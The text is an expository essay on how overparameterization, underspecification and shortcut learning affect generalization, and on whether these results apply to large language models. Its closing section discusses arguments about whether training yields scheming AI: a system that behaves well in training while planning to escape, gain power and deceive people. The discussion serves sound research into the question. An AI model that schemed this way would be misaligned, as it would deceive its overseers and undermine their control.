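| Fixed random features, output weights starting at zero | Peak at the threshold, then shrink towards zero | Exact formulas for very large models |
| Lazy scaling, random starting function | Shrink to a level set by the starting function | Theory of the infinite-width limit |
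| Lazy scaling, starting function subtracted | Shrink towards zero | The same theory, and Geiger and colleagues' experiments |
| Feature-learning scaling, fixed number of steps, same batches | Shrink towards zero | Yang and Hu's theorem, and Vyas and colleagues' experiments |
| Feature-learning scaling, training to an exact fit | Small on clean images, large with noisy labels | Experiments only |

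The last two rows differ because a guarantee for any fixed number of steps does not cover training that continues until the fit is exact. Suppose the difference between two runs starts at 1/√n for networks of width n and doubles every 1,000 steps. Quadrupling the width halves the difference, but 1,000 more steps undo that gain. For any given number of steps, some width keeps the runs close, but no finite width does so for every number of steps.

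Noise and weight decay can prevent this drift by removing the influence of the starting weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A mean field view of the landscape of two-layer neural networks*, proved that this happens in the infinite-width limit. Because the width goes to infinity before the training time does, the result doesn't give the width needed for two long runs to agree. No general theorem yet guarantees that two deep networks of ordinary width will agree when both are trained to an exact fit.

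## What extra capacity does to behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A test set from the training distribution can't measure how a model behaves when inputs vary in a direction that was constant in the training data.

A linear model shows how much a test set can miss. Suppose the correct weights are w and a model has learned w + v instead. Let the inputs vary independently along each direction, with mean zero. Call the variance along direction i λᵢ in the training data and rᵢ in the new setting. The average squared error is then

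λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … on test data,

r₁v₁² + r₂v₂² + … in the new setting.

A mistake of size 10 in a direction with variance λ = 0.000001 adds 0.0001 to the test error, but it adds 100 if that direction has variance 1. If λ is zero, the mistake adds nothing to the test error, however many test examples we collect.

### A unique but unintended solution

Suppose a classifier sees two features. The intended one is +1 or −1 and the accidental one is +3 or −3, and in training they always have the same sign. The training inputs are (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. Fitting either label exactly requires the weights to satisfy the same equation, w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

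The weights (1, 0) satisfy this equation and use only the intended feature. Gradient descent from zero instead finds the minimum-norm solution, (0.1, 0.3), whose squared length is 0.1, compared with 1 for the intended weights. On the input (1, −3), where the features conflict, this solution outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and so follows the accidental feature. Every run from zero ends at these weights, so the network always behaves in this unintended way on conflicting inputs, even though its test error is zero.

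The effect of extra capacity here depends on which features it adds. Features that are always zero in training get zero weight, so they don't change the output. With k extra copies of the intended feature, the output on the conflicting input is (k − 8)/(k + 10), which is positive once k exceeds 8. Adding one copy of the accidental feature instead lowers the output from −0.8 to −0.89.

More varied data would remove the ambiguity. If the training set also contained (1, −3) with label +1, the only exact fit would be (1, 0).

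### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where an accidental feature improves predictions on that distribution. In those cases we would expect every run to have the same defect, whereas the defects of an underspecified pipeline can vary with arbitrary choices such as the seed.

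Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, whose parameters are the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first pair predicts a peak with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 5 percent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

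They found the same problem with real data. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different set of representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on a "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135. They also trained 50 image networks that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 75.9 percent with a spread of about 0.1 points, but the networks handled shifted images substantially differently.

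Varying the seed reveals only some of the solutions that fit the data. In the two-feature example it would reveal only one, because every run that starts from zero finds the same weights. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their protocol as a conservative indicator.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) searches for alternatives more directly, by training several networks together and penalizing them for responding to the same changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, validation accuracy cannot identify the model that will work off-distribution, and that scaling up data and architectures alone cannot supply the missing knowledge.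 The claim about data holds only for more examples from the same distribution. More varied data can supply that knowledge, as the counterexample (1, −3) shows, and the paper lists data from several environments as one way to do so.

### Equal error, different weaknesses

D'Amour and colleagues also analyze how the number of parameters affects underspecification. Their model is the minimum-norm fit to n training examples, using N features that are the outputs of hidden units drawn at random and then fixed. Each input has d numbers, and the correct answer is a noiseless linear function of them. As n, N and d go to infinity with their ratios fixed, chance differences in error average out, so almost every draw of the hidden units gives the same ordinary test error.

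The draws can still make different mistakes. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0, 0), and two draws, models A and B, have learned (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, both models have a mean squared error of 0.25. The mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.5, twice the error, as expected when mistakes are unrelated. If we add 2 to the second feature of every input, model A's error rises to 1.25 while model B's stays at 0.25.

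The researchers construct their shift in a similar way:

1. Train a model with one draw of the hidden units and find the linear part of its response to the input.
2. Remove the component that points along the correct weights. What remains is a mistake.
3. Move every test input a short distance in the direction of that mistake.

With 80 inputs, such a shift raised the targeted model's error about threefold but barely affected a model with a different draw. The shift is small compared with the length of a typical input.

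They emphasize that the mistakes of two draws are nearly unrelated over a wide range of sizes, but their formulas also show that the mistakes become more closely related when N is large enough. The table gives the results for ReLU units and three training examples per input dimension.

| Random features per training example, N/n | Mean squared difference between two draws, divided by the error of one |
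|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| Infinitely many | 0 |

With infinitely many features, as in the random Fourier feature model, every random draw of the features produces the same learned function. But with limited examples per input dimension, that function is still partly wrong, and a shift in the inputs chosen to hurt the model from one draw hurts the models from all draws equally.

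The formulas also imply that once N exceeds n, adding features does not change the linear part of the response averaged over draws. It only brings individual draws closer to this average. In this model, added capacity past the threshold therefore reduces the differences between runs but does not correct the error they share.

### Shortcuts and memorized exceptions

Real training sets often contain a few exceptions to an accidental pattern. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that these rare exceptions often don't fix large models, although a single exception was enough to fix the two-weight model.

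One of their tasks was to recognize blond hair in face photographs from the CelebA dataset, where few of the blond people are men. Another, Waterbirds, was to tell water birds from land birds when most appear on a matching background. A third used synthetic data. They trained ResNet10 networks of widths 1 to 96 for CelebA and classifiers on random features for the other two. They gave the rare groups more weight in the loss to counter the imbalance. The table shows the error in percent on the group with the highest error.

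| Data | Best model too small to fit exactly | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | Above 60 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5 | About 55 |

Average test error improved with size on all three, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

Extending the two-feature example shows the mechanism. Suppose 99 training examples follow the pattern and one is an exception, (1, −3) with label +1. With two weights, the only exact fit is still (1, 0). Now give each example a private feature that is zero for all other examples and whose square is 10, equal to the squared length of the two main features together. The minimum-norm fit puts about 0.33 on the intended feature and 0.22 on the accidental one. The model has learned the shortcut and memorized the training exception, whose private feature brings the output to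 exactly 1. A new exception lacks that feature, so its output is 0.33 − 0.65, or about −0.31, and the model misclassifies it.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for classification. In their model, the intended feature is noisy and the accidental one is nearly exact. Memorizing an example requires putting weight on features unrelated to the label, which lengthens the weight vector. The minimum-norm rule therefore favors solutions that memorize few examples. Suppose 100 of 200,100 training examples are exceptions. A model that relies on the accidental feature has to memorize those 100. If the noise in the intended feature has variance 1, that feature has the wrong sign in about 16 percent of examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorize at least about 31,000.

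Under conditions like these, the theorem gives an error of at least two thirds on the worst group with enough unrelated features. The error is below one quarter when there are no unrelated features and the rare groups are given extra weight.

The extra weight on rare groups fails in large models because, when an exact fit exists, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin separator whatever positive weight each example has. Discarding examples works better. Sagawa and colleagues removed majority examples until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4 percent of the CelebA data. A large network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1 percent on the worst group and 11.1 percent on average. The small network trained on all the data, with extra weight on the rare groups, had an error of 25.6 percent on the worst group and 11.3 percent on average.

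On the balanced subsets, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. In the synthetic data, extra size also stopped doing harm when exceptions were as common as ordinary examples, or when the accidental feature was noisy enough compared with the intended one. When the researchers trained on the full image datasets without extra weight on the rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Extra capacity did not create the preference for the shortcut in these experiments. When the exceptions are weighted heavily, a small model that uses the shortcut has a high training loss because it gets them wrong, while a large model can use the shortcut and still keep its loss low by memorizing them.

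### A proof that larger models are more robust

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. They study covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the answer for any given input does not. Their inputs are Gaussian, the answers are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the model is the minimum-norm fit on random features. They call a shift hard if it moves the inputs' variance towards directions in which the training inputs varied little.

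Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, for shifts that keep the total variance the same, adding random features past the interpolation threshold never raises the error on shifted inputs. For hard shifts, it also never widens the gap between that error and the ordinary test error. As the number of features varies, the two errors lie on a straight line, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues also cite a similar pattern in image classifiers, where each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to come with about 1.7 extra points on a shifted version of its test set.

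In their formulas, with no ridge penalty, the improvement past the threshold comes entirely from falling variance, while the bias stays constant. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' analysis, in which extra features make runs more alike without correcting the errors they share.

Two of Sagawa and colleagues' three tests also used random features, so the type of model does not explain the disagreement. Several assumptions do.

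Under covariate shift, the best prediction for a given input is the same in training and in use. This is not true of Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic data. When the intended feature is too noisy to decide a case, the accidental one is useful evidence in training because it is usually right, but among the exceptions it is always wrong. Sagawa and colleagues also measure the error on the worst group, while Tripuraneni and colleagues average over all the shifted inputs.

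Tripuraneni and colleagues further assume that the correct weights are random, with the same typical size in every direction. For such a target, the minimum-norm solution is the best guess on average. If w₁ and w₂ are independent Gaussian weights of this kind and we know only that w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, their expected values are 0.1 and 0.3. The solution is unintended in the two-feature example because we wanted only one particular feature to count, and nothing in the training data indicates this.

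Finally, they assume that the training inputs vary at least a little in every direction. The two-feature example violates this assumption because its training inputs do not vary along (3, −1). For ordinary linear regression with more examples than features, the error they derive is proportional to the average of rᵢ/λᵢ, so it grows without limit as the training variance approaches zero in any direction where rᵢ is not zero.

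The paper also shows that its conclusions do not always hold, even in the setting it analyzes. If the shift changes the total variance, the bias can rise as features are added. Even with a ridge penalty tuned on ordinary data, the error under a hard shift can rise and then fall again as the model grows.

### Which shifts capacity helps with

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a more detailed answer for linear models that overfit benignly. Suppose a shift multiplies the variances of the k strong directions by α and those of the weak directions by β. The cost of fitting noise of variance s² is then roughly

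s² (αk/n + βn/R),

where R is the second effective rank of the weak directions. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equal weak ones, the expression in brackets is 0.01α + 0.001β. Ten times as many weak directions reduce the second term to 0.0001β and leave the first unchanged. Overparameterization therefore protects against shifts in the weak directions, but not against shifts in the directions that carry the signal.

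Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, examine how a model comes to rely on an accidental feature even when the answers depend only on the intended one. To measure this reliance, they replace the intended feature with one from an unrelated example, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the water behind it, and calculate how much the output still varies with the original answer.

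The expected reliance on the shortcut is zero when there is enough data to determine all the weights and no penalty. A ridge penalty makes it positive, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a shorter weight vector. The penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss provably lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the reliance. Tuning a model for test loss therefore does not remove the reliance, and some reliance can improve predictions on the training distribution. Experiments with colored digits and CIFAR-10 images support the theory.

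When inputs outnumber examples, the minimum-norm rule acts like a ridge penalty. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, one intended and one accidental, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. Letting the penalty in Bombari and Mondelli's formula go to zero gives the following average weights, as fractions of the correct weight on the intended input.

| Features per training example | Intended feature | Accidental feature |
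|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the number of examples is fixed and the number of inputs grows, the model loses signal and comes to rely on the two kinds of feature almost equally. In this model, each new parameter brings a new input. A random features model can instead gain parameters while its inputs stay the same. Bombari and Mondelli show that it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the degree of overparameterization.

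### When networks use only the simplest feature

The minimum-norm solution gives every useful feature some weight, so enough copies of the intended feature can outweigh the accidental one. In trained networks, the accidental feature can be harder to outweigh. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data in which several features predict the label but differ in complexity, measured as the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, one feature needed one piece and the others needed five.

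They then randomized some of the features at test time and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When they randomized the simplest feature, AUC fell to 0.5, the value for random guessing, even though the complex features were intact. When they randomized all the complex features instead, AUC stayed at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, and adding more complex features did not change it.

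These datasets are artificial, so it is easy to say what counts as a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity more generally. A network is simple if its outputs barely change when we keep only a few directions of the input. The paper establishes simplicity bias in this sense for networks with one hidden layer.

A preference for simplicity can do harm even when the data contain no obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can do worse on one group than another even when the groups are equally common, because one group's examples are more complex for the model. Balancing the data, which worked for Sagawa and colleagues, would not remove this disparity.

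### Different optimizers, different responses

Which features a network uses also depends on the optimizer. In the volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues, a fully connected network trained with SGD and one trained with Adam had typical errors within 0.00002 of each other, but their predictions differed by about 0.06. Across all the architectures, switching the optimizer changed predictions by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error.

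The researchers also fed the networks artificial histories in which volatility was average on every day except one, when it was up to four standard deviations above or below the mean. Convolutional networks trained with different optimizers differed in how they responded to a shock on the most recent day, including how strongly they damped large shocks. Recurrent networks trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to earlier days.

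When the researchers used the forecasts to rank stocks and build portfolios, these differences affected the amount of trading, which varied by up to 58 percent between models with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs. The experiments did not vary width, so they don't show whether larger networks would depend less on the choice of optimizer.

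## Whether these results apply to large language models

The theory of exact fits assumes that a model trains on a fixed dataset until it fits every example. These assumptions match some stages of a large language model's training much better than others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behavior. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

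### Pretraining on fresh text

The pretraining loss on a token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats. An exact fit would give every token a probability of 1 and a loss of zero.

*EfficientLLM* (2025) describes how DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, was trained on nearly five times as much text, and performed better. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who want a model that takes little compute to run now use far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's developers did.

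| Model | Parameters | Distinct training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | About 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Models built to be cheap to run | Varies | Varies | Up to 2,000 |
| Largest model in Kim and colleagues' repeated-text experiments | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 0.14 |

At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, an exact fit is almost certainly impossible. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a loss of about 1.9 nats (2.7 bits) per token would remain with unlimited data. If that loss comes from real randomness in the text, memorizing 20 tokens takes about 55 bits, and a parameter usually has 16 or 32. At Gopher's ratio, the same calculation gives 3 bits per parameter, so the number of bits alone doesn't rule out an exact fit.

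Training on a single pass through the text prevents a model from fitting it completely. Suppose "a cup of" is followed by "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent of the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. The best prediction assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an average loss of 0.67 nats. In a single pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so its loss on new training text also estimates its test loss and cannot average less than 0.67 in this example. The model could memorize some passages afterwards, but it is not trained on them again to complete the fit.

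Larger models still do better in this regime. The usual description is the Chinchilla scaling law,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the irreducible uncertainty of text, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. A larger N reduces the second term because the model captures more of the patterns in the text. That is the first descent of the double descent curve. The second descent begins only after an exact fit, so it cannot explain the improvement.

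In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) claims that larger models are simpler, but his claim covers only models with zero training error. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expects powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", in which case the claim would not apply to them. Hubinger also argues that the training procedure's inductive biases matter before the model fits its training data exactly, especially when training is short.

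A linear model supports him on this last point. Suppose it is trained by SGD on fresh examples with uncorrelated features and a step size of 0.1. After t steps, the average error in the weight on a feature of variance λ is about e^(−0.1λt) times its starting value. After a million steps, almost none of the initial error remains for a feature of variance 1, but about 90 percent remains for a feature of variance 0.000001, and this error will affect predictions if that feature begins to vary more. The starting weights and the optimizer can therefore still matter even though abundant data makes the second descent irrelevant.

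Vyas and colleagues' results are the most relevant to this stage among those on agreement between runs. They trained mostly on new data and found that the outputs of wide networks converged. Their tests used ordinary held-out examples, so they don't show whether wide language models agree on unusual inputs.

### When text is repeated

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. If developers respond by repeating text, pretraining moves towards the regime the theory describes. Kim and colleagues studied this by training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several epochs on the same 200 million tokens.

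With the customary weight decay of 0.1, the models overfit again. Too many epochs raised the loss on held-out text, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. The larger model had fewer layers, which may partly explain its worse result. When the researchers also tuned the weight decay, loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best values were 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 3.2, from the smallest model to the largest. Similarly, the best ridge penalty removes the error peak in Hastie and colleagues' regression model.

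The table gives losses in nats per token. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained with different seeds.

| Training recipe, 200 million tokens | Held-out loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model with weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 | Measured |
| Single 300-million-parameter model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| Infinitely large single model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
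| Infinite ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, same settings | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, settings chosen for ensembles | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Later work confirms that weight decay is important. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Its loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 when they used much stronger weight decay and retuned the other settings. Adding training on randomly masked text reduced the loss slightly further, by about 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and 0.03 for the two largest models. Even with strong regularization, having less text hurt large models more than small ones.

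Several teams have added overfitting to the scaling law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) includes a penalty that grows with model size and with the number of repetitions, and Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a law in which overfitting grows with parameters and shrinks with distinct data. The size of such a penalty depends on the training recipe. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show that fixed settings can make the best achievable loss rise as the computing budget grows. In their fits, the best weight decay is proportional to

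N^0.398 × R^0.660 / U^0.870,

where R is the number of epochs and U is the number of distinct tokens. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about 2.5 times the weight decay. The preference for good fits that makes large models work here is mostly explicit, because someone has to choose the penalty and increase it with size.

Repeated text can harm a language model even when most of its training text is new. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10 percent of each training run to repeated documents and varied the number of repetitions. Test loss peaked at an intermediate number, 1.0 to 4.2 percent above a run with no repetition. A model with 344 million parameters did worst with about 155 repetitions of a 4.5-million-token pool, when it was no better than a model trained without repetition using 67 percent of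 the computation. A model a tenth of that size did worst with about 1,400 repetitions of 50,000 tokens. A linear regression with duplicated examples produced a similar peak. So a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can be too small to memorize its whole training set and still have ample capacity to memorize a harmful part of it.

### Disagreement between language models

The ensemble results also measure agreement between runs. Suppose one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, and another gives the reverse. Whichever word comes next, the two models' average loss is 0.92 nats. Kim and colleagues' ensembles average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale, which here gives each word 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, a gain of 0.22 nats either way. With this kind of averaging, the gain always measures how far the members' predictions are from the ensemble's, so it depends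 only on their disagreement.

For the 300-million-parameter models, the estimated gain from an infinite ensemble is 3.57 − 3.34 = 0.23 nats per token, about as much disagreement as in the example. Yet the losses of separate runs had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced most of the gain.

Greater size does not seem to remove this disagreement. In the limit of infinite size, the estimated loss is 3.43 nats per token for the best single model and 3.17 for the best ensemble. The ensemble's members cannot do better on average than the best single model, so they must still disagree by at least 0.26 nats per token. These estimates are extrapolated from four model sizes, and the researchers deliberately let the ensemble members overfit more. Still, they are evidence against the idea that more parameters make language models agree when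 data are scarce.

### Generalization bounds for language models

The compression bounds that Wilson favors also cover language models, but they depend on what counts as an example. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so a bound that assumes independent examples has to treat each document as one example, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds what the average loss would be if every context in the training text stayed fixed and its next token were drawn again from the true distribution.

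The bound applies to a modified model, whose weights they round to b bits each and whose predictions they mix with a small amount of uniform guessing. With probability at least 1 − δ, this model's expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + the increase in training loss from rounding.

V is the number of possible tokens, S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is about (N/D) × b × ln 2. With 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, C is about 0.10. If S and the increase in loss from rounding are both about 0.1, the four terms are 1.1, 0.03, 0.46 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.7 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats and the training loss is around 2, so the bound is informative but loose.

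Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly published models, using checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter. As the models grew, S and the error from rounding fell. The two largest terms did not fall, because they depend on C, which stays constant when parameters and tokens grow in proportion.

To argue that C should shrink too, they estimate how much information a model takes from its training text. A sender could transmit the text by using the model to compress each token, with sender and recipient both training their copies of the model on that token before the next is sent. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses along the way. If the recipient already had the final model, the message would need only the final loss for each token, so the difference between the two lengths estimates an upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia,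 this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A hundred times the parameters and text would then mean about ten times the information in total, but only a tenth as much per token. This version of the bound is looser at Pythia's sizes, though the researchers expect it to become the tighter one at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. It also doesn't explain why training losses follow the curve that makes the information grow so slowly.

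A low next-token loss leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined. Suppose one context in a million contains an unusual request, and the model's loss there is 10 nats higher than it should be. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, while the bound allows a gap about 170,000 times as large. Contexts that never occur in the training text contribute nothing to this average. As a model writes a long answer, its context fills with its own earlier tokens, which may differ from anything people wrote. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a model's generated text may matter more than its loss on natural text.

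### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can easily reach an exact fit. With 10,000 example answers of 500 tokens each, a model with 7 billion parameters has 1,400 parameters per token. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. In a linear model, gradient descent would then end at the exact fit closest to those starting weights instead of the one with the smallest weights.

Suppose pretraining ended at the weights (3, 0), and the only fine-tuning example again has features (1, 2) and answer 5. On the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the example, the model predicts 6 both before and after fine-tuning. A second model whose pretraining ended at (1, 1) would predict 1 both times. Fine-tuning therefore preserves the model's earlier behavior, good or bad, wherever the fine-tuning examples have no influence.

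This argument carries over to a network only if fine-tuning is nearly lazy. Kim and colleagues have some indirect evidence on how far the weights move. They continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text in separate runs. Averaging the weights from these runs worked slightly better than ensembling the models, whereas averaging the weights of models trained from scratch gave nearly random performance. Runs from one pretrained model therefore seem to stay in the same region of weight space.

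Even so, the models did not learn the same function, since an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 percent accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 35.8 percent for a single model. Weight decay did not help in this experiment, perhaps because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. The experiment also had more tokens than parameters, so it is a poor test of what happens when a model fits a small fine-tuning set exactly.

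### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become its training data. Training usually maximizes

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts. Staying close to the start is then an explicit penalty, and it applies to the probabilities of answers instead of the weights.

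*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that, when several ways of answering earn the same reward, favors the one closest to the base model. If training could set the probabilities freely, the optimum would multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this formula to a prompt with three possible answers and compares the result with that of gradient ascent on reward alone, run with very small steps and one adjustable score per answer. Probabilities are in percent.

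| Answer | Reward | Start | Best with β = 0.5 | No penalty, once C has fallen to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 81 | 96 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

With the penalty, A remains six times as likely as B. Without it, A becomes about 33 times as likely, even though both earn the same reward, because the model produces A more often at the start and so training reinforces it more often. This is a form of implicit regularization, but it favors whatever the model already tended to do. If A is a lucky shortcut and B is sound reasoning that reaches the same result, training makes the shortcut more likely.

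The number of parameters does not appear in this calculation, so the calculation gives no reason to expect larger models to be more tightly determined. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training, and the model's behavior on other prompts depends on how changes to its shared weights generalize. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems assume a fixed set of examples, but at this stage the model generates its own data, and there is no widely accepted counterpart for language models trained this way. Details of the method do matter in experiments. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of estimating the penalty during training and finds that those giving unbiased gradients lead to better performance, both on tasks like the training tasks and on different ones.

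### What developers do not disclose

Developers of the most capable commercial models usually don't publish their parameter counts, how often they repeat each text, or how much weight decay they use. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell how close pretraining comes to memorizing its data. Chudnovsky and colleagues believe that developers have used up the high-quality public text and now have to repeat it. If so, the repeated-text experiments would be more relevant, but those experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

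For the later stages of training, outsiders would need to know the fine-tuning examples, the rewards, the strength of any penalty and the reference model. They also can't repeat the training with a different seed, so they can't check whether a model's behavior on unusual inputs comes from the data or from one particular run.

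## The argument from generalization to scheming, premise by premise

A scheming AI system would behave well in training because good behavior serves some other goal, which it would pursue once it could get away with it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes scheming as planning to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking that the system shares their interests. A schemer and a well-intentioned system could give the same answers throughout training, so whether training would produce a schemer depends on how it selects among systems that do equally well. The same question arises in a simpler form when different networks fit the training data exactly.

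Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, presents a counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because playing along in training helps with nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

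### A parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody, which argues that trained networks should overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can give almost any output on that data. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits. Since trained networks usually do generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

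Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about 10 to the power of 430,100,828 different functions. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of them get all 992 training problems right. A function picked at random from these would solve only about 5,000 of the remaining problems, and roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million would solve more than half. Yet the trained network generalized to new problems.

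The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more bad functions. Belrose and Pope say wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and "never generalize worse". A footnote limits this claim to networks that use µP, the rule described earlier for adjusting starting weights and learning rates to width.

They trace the mistake in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor one. The principle works for dice because people make them to be fair. Even with dice, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treated every orientation as equally likely, we would expect dice to land on a corner, which they almost never do. So one kind of network isn't more likely just because there are more networks of that kind.

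A defender of counting could apply the principle only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI system had a "goal slot" that drove its behavior, we could spread our probability evenly over goals without also spreading it evenly over behaviors, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope reject this picture because they think a goal is a way of describing patterns in behavior. They also argue that keeping a general-purpose planner separate from its goal is inefficient, because the network must store information that matters only for goals it doesn't have. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

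### The same evidence as a reason for concern

Hubinger (2019) had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the success of large networks. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he reasons that a model at the interpolation threshold has perhaps one realistic way to fit its data. A larger model has many, so SGD's bias can affect which one it learns. Since test error then falls, he infers that the fits SGD is biased toward generalize well. He takes this as strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on an implicit bias toward functions that are simple and quick to compute.

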